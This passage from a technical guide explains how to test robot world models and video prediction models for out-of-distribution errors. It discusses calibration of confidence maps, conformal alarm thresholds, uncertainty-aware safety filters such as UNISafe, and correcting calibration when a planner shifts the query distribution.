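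Models that performed well on the task did not always get good prediction scores. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were poor after a few steps, perhaps because their policies had learned to compensate. LeWM has no trained policy and depends on planning with its model. It scored well over ten steps with images but failed the task, which requires accurate predictions over a longer time.

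The study did not measure uncertainty. Adding an ensemble to each model and separating the starting states inside the training region from those outside it would provide Models 2 and 4 of the experiment above.

Latent rollout consistency is a useful check on the dynamics because it needs only recorded observations and actions, which a tester can also get from a real robot. If the score is already low from familiar starts, there is little point in asking whether uncertainty works from unfamiliar ones. A high score needs more care:

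- A model that gives nearly the same latent state for everything is easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also check whether the true positions and speeds can be recovered from the latent state.
- The encoder may give an unfamiliar image a familiar latent state. The prediction and the encoding could then agree although both are wrong, so the tester still needs the true state where it is available.
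- R² depends on how varied the test states are. With the same error variance of 1, it is 75% if the encoded states have a variance of 4, and 96% if they have a variance of 25. Inside and outside groups may differ in this way, so the tester should report the errors too.

A low score is also ambiguous, because it can come from noise in the encoder as well as from errors in the dynamics. In one test, the score collapsed with a noisy encoder even though the dynamics were exact.

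### Starting states that the data cannot predict

Some systems, such as the Duffing oscillator described earlier, settle into different long-term behaviours depending on where they start. A pendulum with a constant twisting force can hang still or keep rotating, and a chemical reactor can stay cold or keep burning. Each long-term behaviour is an *attractor* of the real system, and the starting states that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*. If all the recordings come from one basin, they may contain no information about the other basins.

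For example, a system whose state x changes at the rate x − x³ settles at 1 from any positive start and at −1 from any negative start. A second system follows the same rule for positive x but changes at the rate x − x³/9 when x is negative, so it settles at −3 from negative starts. The two rules join smoothly at zero, and a path that starts on the positive side never crosses it. Recordings from positive starts are therefore identical for both systems, however many there are, and no method can determine from them whether a negative start leads to −1 or −3.

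In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this for flexible models without suitable built-in assumptions, and showed that the resulting error is proportional to the volume of the missed basin. One of their two error measures is the share of starting states for which the model gets the long-term behaviour wrong. If the starting states were spread evenly between −2 and 2, a model that has learned only the positive side of the example would be wrong for half of them.

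When a system has only one attractor, every path eventually reaches it, so long recordings from any starting state contain the same long-term behaviour. Göring and colleagues note that most work on learning dynamics has used such systems, which may make models look better at generalising than they are. They argue that systems with several attractors are common, including in neuroscience, ecology and climate science.

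A false return also does the most harm in unseen basins. Suppose a model trained on the positive side predicts that every start leads to 1. From a start of −0.5, the true state goes to −1 while the prediction goes to 1, so the error approaches 2 and stays there. Yet if all the members of an ensemble learned the same resting point, their predictions will converge.

Before scoring, the tester should run the real system or its simulator for a long time from each starting state outside the training region, without external inputs if possible, and record where it ends up. Starting states that lead to behaviour missing from the training data should be grouped separately and scored on whether the model's uncertainty is high and stays high. If a model predicts that behaviour correctly with low uncertainty, the tester should find out what extra information it had.

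An assumption built into the model can legitimately supply such information. If the modeller knows that the system behaves the same way on both sides of zero, the data from the positive side determine the rest, and −1 is the only possible answer. The assumption needs its own evidence, because the same model would confidently predict −1 for the system that settles at −3.

Actions can provide the missing data, because a hard enough push can carry the state from one basin into another. Noise can do this too, but without either, a recording stays in the basin where it began. Göring and colleagues warn that such a crossing may lead to completely different behaviour, so a tester who includes strong pushes in a rollout should check whether the true system changed basins. This can happen even from a familiar starting state, and the model may still predict a return to the resting point in its training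 data.

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so even a correct model will eventually fail a step-by-step comparison with the true path. Göring and colleagues instead compare how much time the predicted and true paths spend in each part of the state space. This is a fairer measure of error over long rollouts of such a system, and the tester can use it to check whether high uncertainty at the start goes with a large difference between the two distributions.

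## Testing models that predict images and video

Video models predict what a camera will record after an action. The four-cell test still applies to them, but the state is no longer a short list of known numbers. One frame does not show how fast things are moving, so the starting state has to be a short clip. The clip does not show anything outside the picture or behind another object.

Errors are also harder to measure. The simplest method compares pixels, usually with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is measured in decibels (dB). For pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

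PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

and higher is better. Suppose a picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains a ball that covers 100 of them and differs from the background by 0.5. A prediction in which the ball has vanished scores 34 dB. A prediction with the ball in the right place, but with the whole picture 0.05 too bright, scores only 26 dB. The pixel score therefore ranks a harmless mistake below a serious one.

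A sharp prediction does not show that a model is inside its training region. A generative video model generates one possible future in full detail, whether or not it was trained on relevant data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, call an output a hallucination if it looks plausible but does not match reality.

If possible, the tester should measure physical outcomes, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions of the ball. A simulator gives the true position, and an object detector can find the ball in the generated frames. The tester should count videos in which the ball vanishes or splits in two as a separate category, because leaving them out would remove some of the worst predictions.

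### Declaring regions for scenes

For a model that predicts images or video, it is better to declare the training region in terms of things the tester can control: the room and background, the objects, the lighting, the camera position, and the robot's actions. Setting a range for each pixel doesn't work, because the number of pixels that change is a poor guide to how the motion will change. Switching on a lamp changes nearly every pixel but has no effect on how a block slides. If the tester replaces a foam block with a rubber one of the same colour, hardly any pixels change, but the new block may not slide at all.

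For a robot arm that has only ever picked up cups slowly in one kitchen, the cells could be:

| | Action inside | Action outside |
|---|---|---|
| **Scene inside** | Slowly picking up a familiar cup | Sweeping the arm quickly across the same table |
| **Scene outside** | Slowly picking up a cup under red light | Sweeping the arm quickly under red light |

Each kind of change to the scene needs its own row, because a model may perform well under red light but badly with a new object.

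The tester then removes every recording that contains the held-out objects or conditions, even if a held-out object appears only in the background. A ready-made image encoder may already have been trained on similar scenes, so the declaration should list each component's training data separately.

An uncertainty estimate based on the first frame can't detect differences that don't show in the image, such as when two cups look the same but one is full of sand. The heavy cup belongs with the changed systems described earlier, not with the unfamiliar scenes.

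### A confidence for each part of the picture

*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces C3, which gives a confidence for each small part of each frame. It works at this level of detail because a single uncertainty score for a whole video is of little use to a robot that needs to know whether the cup shown in its gripper is real.

Their video model is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a video remains. It works in a latent space, where each patch of a frame is a short list of numbers. A second, smaller network reads the video model's internal features and the robot's action. For each number in the latent video, this network, called a probe, estimates the probability that the number is correct to within a tolerance ε. Training works as follows:

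1. The video model predicts the latent value x̂, and the recorded video gives the true value x*.
2. The label y is 1 if |x̂ − x*| ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise.
3. The probe outputs a confidence q and receives the penalty (q − y)², which is the Brier score from the scoring section.
4. The penalty changes only the probe, so the video model learns as it would without it.

One version of the probe has a fixed error tolerance, another sorts errors into bands, and a third takes the tolerance as an extra input. A final step displays the confidences as a coloured map over the video. The probe avoids the need to train several video models, but its training does not determine its output for scenes absent from its training data. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee of calibration holds only within the training distribution.

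They tested this on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. They recorded 50 trajectories, ten in each of five settings: new background objects, new lighting, extra clutter, new objects to grasp, and a gripper that looked different, for example because a towel or soft toy was attached. They gave the video model the same actions and compared its videos with the recordings. In the videos shown in the paper, the confidence maps marked the parts that the model got wrong. Under extreme lighting, for instance, the model recoloured the scene to look more like its training data, and the probe gave low confidence in the recoloured areas.

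All five settings change what the camera sees, and the researchers chose gripper attachments that would not noticeably alter the robot's motion. The test therefore mainly covers new scenes with familiar kinds of action, and doesn't show how C3 responds to an unfamiliar action in a familiar kitchen.

The paper reports an expected calibration error of 0.0998 and a maximum calibration error, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence group, of 0.171. It is unclear whether these figures describe the ordinary tests or the new settings, because the paper prints them beside the results for the new settings but refers back to the ordinary tests for them. It reports that calibration was only slightly worse in the new settings. On DROID, a more varied robot dataset, the expected and maximum errors on ordinary test videos were 0.073 and 0.174.

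The paper shows example maps for detection but reports no AUROC or false-alarm rate. On ordinary test videos, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for the fixed-tolerance version and −0.17 for the adjustable-tolerance version. These values should be negative, because high confidence should go with low error. In a separate comparison, C3's correlation with error was −0.36, while the variance among repeated videos from the same model had a correlation of 0.42. The variance ranked errors slightly better, but it requires generating several videos.

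#### What 50 trajectories can show

Even if a clear warning had appeared in all ten trajectories of one setting, the true warning rate there could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. If one had appeared in all 50 trajectories across the five settings, the lower limit would be 94%, assuming a warning is equally likely in each setting.

Each video contains thousands of patches, which makes a calibration plot look smooth, but patches from the same video tend to have correlated errors. If ten videos have 10,000 patches each, and the errors of any two patches in a video have a correlation of 0.1, then by the formula from the scoring section, the 100,000 patches are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. All 50 trajectories also come from one kind of robot in one toy kitchen. They are enough to show that the method can work on a real robot, and would have exposed a complete failure, but they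 can't establish a reliable detection rate for any single setting.

The background can also keep the calibration error low even when the model is far too confident around the gripper. Suppose 90% of patches show an unmoving background, where the confidence is 0.95 and 95% of patches are correct. The other 10% are around the gripper, where the confidence is 0.8 but only 30% are correct. The expected calibration error is only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Mei and colleagues mention that most of their patches have small errors, so a tester who repeats their experiment should score the gripper and the moving objects separately. Filming the unaltered kitchen as well would show how often the maps give a false alarm.

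Calibration also depends on how the model generates its videos. When the researchers switched to diffusion forcing, which gives different frames different amounts of noise, the expected calibration error rose to about 0.33 because the confidence became much too low. A test should therefore use the same generation settings as the planner.

### Calibration depends on the error counted as correct

A confidence map gives the probability that each patch is correct, so its calibration depends on how much error a patch can have and still count as correct. Suppose a map gives 100 patches a confidence of 0.8, and the error is below 0.10 in 55 of them, below 0.15 in 80 and below 0.30 in 95. For these patches, the map is badly overconfident with a tolerance of 0.10, calibrated with 0.15 and underconfident with 0.30.

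Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this effect in practice in *ConfAL-WM*. They attached a probe like C3's to EVAC, a robot video model with 2.3 billion parameters, and used the probe's confidence to choose which recordings to train on next. On 50 generated videos, they kept the confidence maps fixed and varied only how large an error could be and still count as correct. Calibration appeared to improve as this tolerance grew. Near the tolerance they mainly used, the probe was clearly overconfident in latent space. It looked better calibrated when they measured errors in pixels, but they warn that the two scales are not comparable.

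A probe that takes the tolerance as an input can avoid part of this problem if the tester queries and scores it at the same tolerance. Liu and colleagues did so in another test, on 250 held-out episodes, and compared probes that had trained with different ranges of tolerance:

| Tolerances in training | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.29, taken from the training errors | 0.004 | 0.822 |
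| 0.20 to 0.70, set by hand | 0.106 | 0.811 |

The two probes' calibration errors differ by a factor of 26, but the probes separate good patches from bad ones almost equally well. Part of the calibration gap arises because the test used tolerances between 0.05 and 0.29, and the second probe had never trained on the lower half of that range.

The good calibration figure of 0.004 also applies only to single denoising steps, in which the model starts from a partly noised copy of the true video. The overconfidence appeared when the model generated whole videos, which is how a planner would use it. The two tests differ in other ways, but a tester should not rely on single-step calibration alone.

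The maps were better at ranking errors than at locating them. The rank correlation between predicted risk and error was 0.54 for patches and about 0.6 for whole tasks, though with only 50 tasks, the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.75. The 5% of patches with the highest predicted risk included about 22% of the 5% with the largest errors, compared with 5% by chance. A planner could use such a map to decide when to distrust a video, but ignoring only the riskiest 5% of patches would leave most of the worst ones in place.

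These test episodes came from the same collection of tasks as the probe's training data, so the results don't show what happens outside the training region. In a four-cell test, the tester should set the tolerance to the error the user can accept, for example a gripper position within a centimetre of the truth, and use the same tolerance in every cell. If the tolerance is looser in the cells outside the training region, an overconfident model can appear calibrated there.

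### Redrawn scenes, ignored actions and diverging rollouts

Hansen and Wang examined where a video model goes wrong. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games, and kept ten more tasks entirely out of its training. The model has an encoder that compresses each frame, a dynamics network that predicts the next latent state from the action, and a decoder that draws the result. They describe three failures:

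- **An unfamiliar scene becomes a familiar one.** Given a new maze, the encoder and decoder may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data. The error exists before the model has predicted anything.
- **The model ignores the action.** It produces a plausible video that hardly depends on the command, for the reasons given in the section on unseen actions.
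- **The rollout diverges.** Something impossible happens after several steps, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The researchers use the shuffling check described earlier to detect ignored actions. They calculate the action shuffle ratio by dividing the one-step error with shuffled actions by the error with the correct actions, and count actions as ignored when the ratio is below 1.1. To measure divergence, they subtract the PSNR of a video that repeats the last frame from the PSNR of the model's rollout. A result of zero or less means that the repeated frame scored at least as well as the rollout.

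The table shows these measures for the original model on ten of its training tasks and on the ten unseen ones:

| Measure | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of a frame | 37.7 dB | 17.4 dB |
| Action shuffle ratio | 1.59 | 1.12 |
| Rollout compared with a frozen frame | +3.0 dB | −12.4 dB |

A 20 dB drop in reconstruction means the squared error is about a hundred times larger. Much of the failure on unseen tasks therefore comes from the encoder and decoder rather than the predicted dynamics. A tester should always run this reconstruction check first, because a dynamics network can't be expected to predict correctly if it receives the wrong maze. The reconstruction failed here because the encoder's training was too narrow. Wan 2.1 VAE, which is publicly available, reconstructed the unseen tasks at 36.6 dB without extra training.

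The cut-off of 1.1 is a convention, and the test data can determine which side of it a model falls on. On the same unseen tasks, the original model's ratio was 1.08 when the test actions came from an expert policy and 1.16 when they came from people playing. The ratio also depends on how much of the error the action could explain. The correct cart model scored 68 in the earlier example because the push determined the outcome except for a little noise. In a video, a model that responds perfectly to actions could still score close to 1 if the action moves only a few pixels and most of the error has other causes.

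#### How well the warning signals predict error

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that need no extra training:

- The **round-trip residual** turns the predicted latent state into a picture, encodes that picture again, and measures how far the result is from the original prediction.
- **Flow instability** measures how much the predicted frame still changes during the later denoising steps.
- **Seed variance** measures how much the predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise.

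All three tend to rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so the researchers divide each by the typical amount of motion in the task. On 9,000 held-out sequences, the rank correlation between each signal and the quality of the rollout was about −0.80. The AUROC for detecting the two kinds of failure was also high, but the amount of motion did well by itself:

| Signal | Action ignored | Rollout diverged |
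|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The result for motion probably follows from the definition of divergence. If little moves, a frozen frame is a nearly perfect prediction, so the rollout often fails to beat it and counts as diverged. Dividing a signal by a small amount of motion also makes the signal large. Part of the signals' success may therefore come from detecting still scenes. The signals add more for ignored actions, where motion alone does clearly worse.

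These figures all come from the 200 training tasks, so they measure how well the signals find errors inside the declared region. The evidence from unseen tasks is more limited. The average round-trip residual was higher on unseen tasks (3.86) than on the ten training tasks (1.33), as it should be. But when the researchers retrained only the dynamics network on random actions from the unseen tasks, the residual rose from 3.77 to 4.17, even though the rollouts improved slightly. A full test would need the AUROC between familiar and unseen tasks, and the correlation with error within the unseen tasks.

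#### What added data repaired

The paper argues that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage. Its simplest remedy was to train for longer and sample each task equally often, so that long games no longer dominated training. Across the 200 training tasks, this raised the action shuffle ratio by 0.29 and improved rollouts by 0.9 dB. It did not improve the encoder's reconstruction on unseen tasks, which stayed at about 17 dB.

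The researchers then used several methods to collect 50 trajectories for each unseen task, and retrained both the encoder and the dynamics network. One method, which they call curiosity, chose actions for which the model's round-trip residual was high. The task score runs from 0 to 1, and random behaviour without any model scores 0.118.

| Added data | Reconstruction | Rollout compared with a frozen frame | Shuffle ratio | Task score |
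|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 dB | −12.5 dB | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No movement | 34.7 dB | +0.7 dB | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 dB | +2.7 dB | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 36.1 dB | +3.0 dB | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 35.9 dB | +2.8 dB | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.1 dB | +3.9 dB | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these | 37.9 dB | +4.0 dB | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Training on almost any new recordings corrected the model's predicted images, even recordings in which the agent never moved. Good control, however, required recordings of informative actions. A planner using the model did worse after training on recordings with no movement or random actions than with no new data. The task scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences between them mean little.

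These results support the claim that missing data caused much of the trouble. They don't show that the model can detect when it is outside its training region, because retraining put the ten tasks inside that region.

### Varied videos are not admitted ignorance

Seed-variance tests use disagreement between samples as a sign that the model lacks data. But a good model should also produce varied samples when the system itself is random, and many models don't.

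*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models on nine scenes whose true odds are known, including a rolling die, a ball at a symmetrical fork, and a roulette wheel. Each model generated 32 videos per scene from the same picture and prompt, with only the random seed changing. Another model read the outcome from each video's last frame. These readings agreed with human ones about 93% of the time, according to the developer's announcement (Sadeghi, 2026, *Introducing CaliBench*).

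The benchmark reports how many videos have a readable outcome and, among those, how far the outcomes are from the true odds. The second measure is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |observed share − true probability|

Most combinations of model and scene were significantly wrong, usually because the videos favoured a few outcomes. Google DeepMind's Veo 3.1 produced the same face of the die every time, a distance of 5/6, or 0.83. With so few videos, even a perfect model would have an average distance of about 0.16 for the die and 0.32 for a lottery with 20 numbers, by chance alone.

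Sadeghi and colleagues stress that their significance test can show that a model is badly calibrated but cannot confirm that it is well calibrated. At the fork, for example, if a model sends the ball left 60% of the time, the test would detect the miscalibration in only about one run out of five.

CaliBench measures only aleatoric uncertainty, so even a perfect score would not show that a model recognises unfamiliar situations. Suppose a model saw only ordinary dice in training and is then given a picture of a die with a visible lead weight on one side. It might still produce all six faces equally often. Those odds would be wrong, and nothing would indicate that the model had no data on weighted dice.

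Comparing separately trained models can reveal the difference. Suppose six models predict which way the ball goes at a fork. In one case, each model sends it left half the time. In the other, three models always send it left and three always send it right. Pooling the videos gives an even split both times. We can separate the cases with

disagreement = entropy of the pooled outcomes − average entropy of each model's outcomes

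where entropy measures the spread in bits. The pooled entropy is 1 bit in both cases. When every model gives even odds, the average entropy is also 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. When each model is certain, the average entropy is zero and the disagreement is 1 bit.

Sampling settings also affect how much the outcomes vary. Sadeghi and colleagues varied the guidance, which controls how closely a video follows its prompt, on the one model that allowed it. Lower guidance gave more varied outcomes but fewer readable ones. The model's knowledge did not change, so a tester who uses seed variance should fix the guidance value before choosing a threshold.

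### Uncertainty that grows with time by design

In the robot test of C3, the video under new lighting got worse as it went on, and the confidence map showed growing uncertainty. That growth alone does not show that the model recognised it was outside its training region, because uncertainty often rises during familiar rollouts too. A developer can even train a model to give wider predictions for later frames, which is sensible because the distant future is harder to predict.

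Suppose a model predicts the cart's position k steps ahead with a standard deviation of √k centimetres, whatever the starting scene. On familiar scenes, the errors have exactly this standard deviation, so the model is calibrated at every prediction length. On unfamiliar scenes, the errors are five times larger. The predicted uncertainty still grows tenfold between step 1 and step 100 and correlates well with the error over time. But the 90% intervals contain only 26% of the true positions at every step, and using the predicted uncertainty at any given step to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar scenes gives an AUROC of 0.5.

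Comparing familiar and unfamiliar rollouts at the same step, as recommended earlier, reveals the problem. C3's lighting test would need a comparison video of the same kitchen and robot actions under ordinary light.

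## Setting a threshold and acting on the result

A robot that plans with a learned model needs a rule for when to distrust a prediction. The usual rule is to raise an alarm whenever the uncertainty score passes a threshold. If the threshold is too low, the robot stops constantly, and if it is too high, the alarm never goes off.

### The conformal recipe

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that set thresholds from held-out data, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. For an alarm, the steps are:

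1. Collect N queries inside the training region that played no part in training the model or its uncertainty measure.
2. Calculate their uncertainty scores and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate α and take the score in position ⌈(1 − α)(N + 1)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Raise an alarm for every new query with a score above the threshold.

With 199 scores and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 190th smallest score, because 0.95 × (199 + 1) = 190.

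If a new inside query comes from the same process as the 199 calibration queries, its score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. This is because the 200 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If no two scores are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It exceeds the threshold only if at least 190 calibration scores lie below it, which puts it among the ten highest. The probability of that is 10/200, and ties can only lower it.

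This proof never mentions outside queries, so it gives no guarantee of detecting them. Even random numbers would satisfy it if we used them as scores, and the alarm would then flag 5% of queries everywhere. Model B from the scoring section has this problem in one of its cells. With a 5% false-alarm rate, its alarm flags about these shares of queries:

| | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|
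| **Familiar starting state** | 5% | 100% |
| **New starting state** | 5% | 100% |

On the sand, the alarm misses 95% of the queries with familiar commands, although the threshold meets its guarantee exactly.

The 5% false-alarm rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a single set of 199 scores, the true rate will usually be between about 2.5% and 8.5%. A 5% rate requires at least 19 scores and a 1% rate at least 99, because with fewer scores the threshold's position falls beyond the end of the sorted list.

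Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if queries outside the training region are rare. Suppose one query in 1,000 is outside the region, and the detector flags all of these but also 5% of the queries inside it. Among 100,000 queries, it will flag 100 outside ones and about 5,000 inside ones, so only about 2% of its alarms will be correct.

### One score per trajectory

The cart's model answers ten queries a second, so a 5% false-alarm rate per query means one false alarm every two seconds on average. Queries from the same trajectory are also related, so the tester can't treat them as exchangeable samples. The solution is to calculate one score for each trajectory and apply the recipe to those scores.

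Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a high quantile of each trajectory's uncertainty, such as the level that 95% of its steps stay below. This guarantees that most new trajectories inside the training region will have at least 95% of their steps below the threshold, which allows up to five false alarms in a trajectory of 100 steps.

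Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, instead set the threshold using the highest score in each trajectory. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 991st smallest of these maximums, and at least 99% of trajectories inside the training region should pass without any alarm. This threshold is higher, so it will miss more queries outside the region.

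### Steering away from uncertain predictions

An alarm may come too late to help, for example when a tower of blocks is already tipping over. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy therefore built UNISafe, a controller that treats high uncertainty as a kind of failure and acts early to avoid it. Its world model predicts latent states from camera images, and it measures uncertainty by how much an ensemble's predictions of the next latent state differ.

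A classifier gives each latent state a margin ℓ, which is negative if the state looks like a failure from the training data. UNISafe combines this with the distance from the uncertainty threshold ε:

m = min(ℓ, κ(ε − u))

Here κ is a positive scaling factor. The combined margin m is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the prediction that led to it was too uncertain. Leaving out a discount factor, the controller then learns a value for every state z:

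V(z) = min( m(z), maxₐ V(z′) )

where z′ is the predicted next state after action a. V is the lowest margin the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means that it can no longer avoid both kinds of failure.

When a person or another program proposes an action, UNISafe predicts the next state and checks that state's value. If the value is above a small limit, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the controller replaces it with the safest action it has found. For the cart, this would rule out a push that is familiar in itself but leaves the cart moving too fast to brake before it reaches unfamiliar positions.

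Seo and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and is controlled only by steering. All 1,000 training trajectories stayed within 0.6 metres of the centre line. Going further counted as a failure, so the model had never seen one. A state is unsafe if the car has passed this limit or can no longer avoid passing it. The table shows how well the controller classified states as safe or unsafe with different uncertainty measures.

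| Uncertainty measure | Safe states classed as safe | Unsafe states classed as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement, calibrated threshold | 93% | 95% |
| The same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 98% | 43% |
| The same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 85% | 96% |
| Variance of the members' mean predictions | 88% | 97% |
| Density of the latent state and action | 98% | 87% |
| Density of the latent state only | 99% | 56% |

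Raising the threshold without changing the uncertainty measure made the controller miss more than half of the unsafe states. Using only the density of the latent state also worked badly, because a model can predict a familiar-looking state after an unfamiliar action.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each controller made 1,000 attempts:

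| Controller | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter for known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter for unfamiliar situations only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with the variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter for known failures, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts, so the success rate rose by only four percentage points. The variance of the means would rank first on failures alone, with slightly fewer than UNISafe, but it left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

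The researchers also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm removing blocks from a Jenga tower. They trained it on 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. When they replayed 50 action sequences that had knocked the tower over, fewer ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with the filter for known failures. Since all 50 sequences were dangerous, this part of the test can't show how often UNISafe interferes with good moves.

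Seo and colleagues state that their statistical guarantee covers the detection component, not the safety of the whole robot. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it or its view. They suggest that any transition scoring above the threshold can reliably count as out-of-distribution, because such scores are rare inside the training region. As the earlier calculation shows, this doesn't follow when queries from outside the region are even rarer.

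UNISafe also does not account for randomness in the system. An egg may slide off a spatula cleanly or flip over, depending on how much oil is under it. Seo and Bajcsy's newer method plans for the worst plausible outcome, using conformal thresholds to decide which outcomes count as plausible. On a real robot arm, it reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

### Other ways to respond

A safety filter is only one possible response to high uncertainty. Four simpler ones are:

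| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter rollouts | The planner stops a rollout when uncertainty passes the threshold | It ignores consequences that come later |
| Penalty | The planner adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each plan's cost | A large predicted benefit can outweigh the penalty |
| Request for data | Someone tries the action under supervision and adds the result to the training data | The trial itself may be dangerous |
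| Safe stop | The robot stops or hands control to a person | Some systems have no safe way to stop |

A low predicted cost can outweigh an uncertainty penalty, which matters most when the model is badly wrong. Suppose one plan has a predicted cost of 10 and an uncertainty of 1, while another has a predicted cost of 2 and an uncertainty of 6. A planner that adds the two numbers picks the second plan, with a total of 8 against 11. The second plan's predicted cost may be low only because the model is wrong about it, and an uncertainty threshold of 5 would have excluded it.

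The safe stop needs testing too, because if the behaviour policy never braked hard, an emergency stop is also outside the training data, and the model may mispredict how far the cart will slide.

### When a planner changes the queries

The conformal proof requires new queries to come from the same process as the calibration queries. A planner breaks this condition because it chooses which states and actions to query, then acts on the predictions it scores highest.

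Selection alone favours plans whose costs the model underestimates, as the first section's example of 300 equally good plans showed. Even if 95% of all the plans' intervals contain the true cost, the chosen plan's interval can be much less likely to do so.

A planner can also make some kinds of query more common. Suppose 90% of the pushes in the cart's calibration data are gentle, with prediction errors below 1 centimetre. The other 10% are hard, with errors spread evenly between 1 and 5 centimetres. Applying the conformal recipe to these errors instead of uncertainty scores gives a 90% interval of about 1 centimetre on either side of the prediction. If half of the planner's pushes are hard, that interval will contain only half of the outcomes, even though the model and the cart are unchanged.

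Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, correct for this by giving each calibration query a weight:

w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

The first ratio compares how often the new and old policies reach the state, and the second compares how often they choose the action there. In the cart example, gentle pushes get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and hard pushes get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The interval that contains 90% of the weighted errors extends 4.2 centimetres on either side. It covers all the gentle pushes and 80% of the hard ones, which restores overall coverage to 90%.

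If the ratios are unknown, a classifier can estimate them by learning to distinguish the planner's queries from the calibration queries. With equal numbers of both, a query that the classifier assigns to the planner with probability h gets the weight h/(1 − h). This needs no outcomes for the planner's queries, so the tester can do it before the robot acts. Mittal and Gupta prove that the coverage is then at least

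1 − α − TV

where TV is the total variation distance between the planner's true query distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply.

A test of the method on DINO-WM used 192 recorded transitions from 15 episodes of a real robot arm. To imitate a change of policy, the test made small movements more common in the calibration samples and large movements more common in the test samples. As this difference grew, the coverage of ordinary 90% intervals fell from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and finally 55.0%. With estimated weights, coverage stayed between 90.3% and 91.8%.

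Weighting reduces the effective number of calibration queries because a few heavily weighted ones dominate. At the largest shift, 500 queries were equivalent to only about 73 equally weighted ones. Capping each weight at 5 raised this to 125, but coverage dropped to 83.8%.

The experiment was also fairly easy for the method. The calibration and test samples came from the same 192 transitions, no planner chose any actions, and the classifier had exactly the right form for the shift the researchers built in. The guarantee covers only single steps and holds on average over queries, so coverage could still be poor for a particular kind of push. It also requires that the dynamics stay the same and that every query the planner makes be possible under the old policy.

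That last condition excludes the outside cells of the four-cell test. If nobody recorded a 10-newton push, π_old is zero for that push and the weight is undefined. Weighting can correct for a planner that often visits the rarer parts of the training region, but it can't extend calibration beyond that region.

Updating the threshold as the agent learns has a different weakness. The agent in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* flags scores far above a running average. If its policy drifts into unfamiliar states and all the scores double, the average soon doubles too and the alarms stop. Srinivasan and colleagues' controller avoids this because it recalibrates using observed errors, but it has to drive into the unfamiliar area to observe them. UNISafe keeps its threshold fixed, but its interventions send the robot along paths that the calibration trajectories may not contain.

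### Comparing the error with the benefit

A fixed threshold also ignores what depends on the prediction. If two actions are nearly tied, a tiny error can make the worse one look better, while a huge error about the colour of the floor changes nothing. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, propose using a model's suggestion only when its predicted benefit is larger than the possible error:

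S − B − ξ > 0

S is the estimated advantage of the suggestion over a reference behaviour that the agent would otherwise follow. B bounds how far the model's errors could distort this estimate, and ξ allows for other error in estimating S, such as from running only a few simulations. If a new route has an estimated saving of 3 seconds and the two error terms add up to 1 second, the cart takes it. If the estimated saving is only half a second, the cart keeps to its usual route, and someone can collect data to find out whether the new one is faster.

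The tester can obtain B with the conformal method. For each calibration decision, the tester subtracts the model's uncertainty estimate from the true error in the predicted advantage. With 199 decisions and α = 5%, B is the uncertainty estimate for the new decision plus the 190th smallest of these differences, or zero if that sum is negative. The chance that the agent accepts a suggestion that brings no benefit is then at most α plus the chance that ξ was too small.

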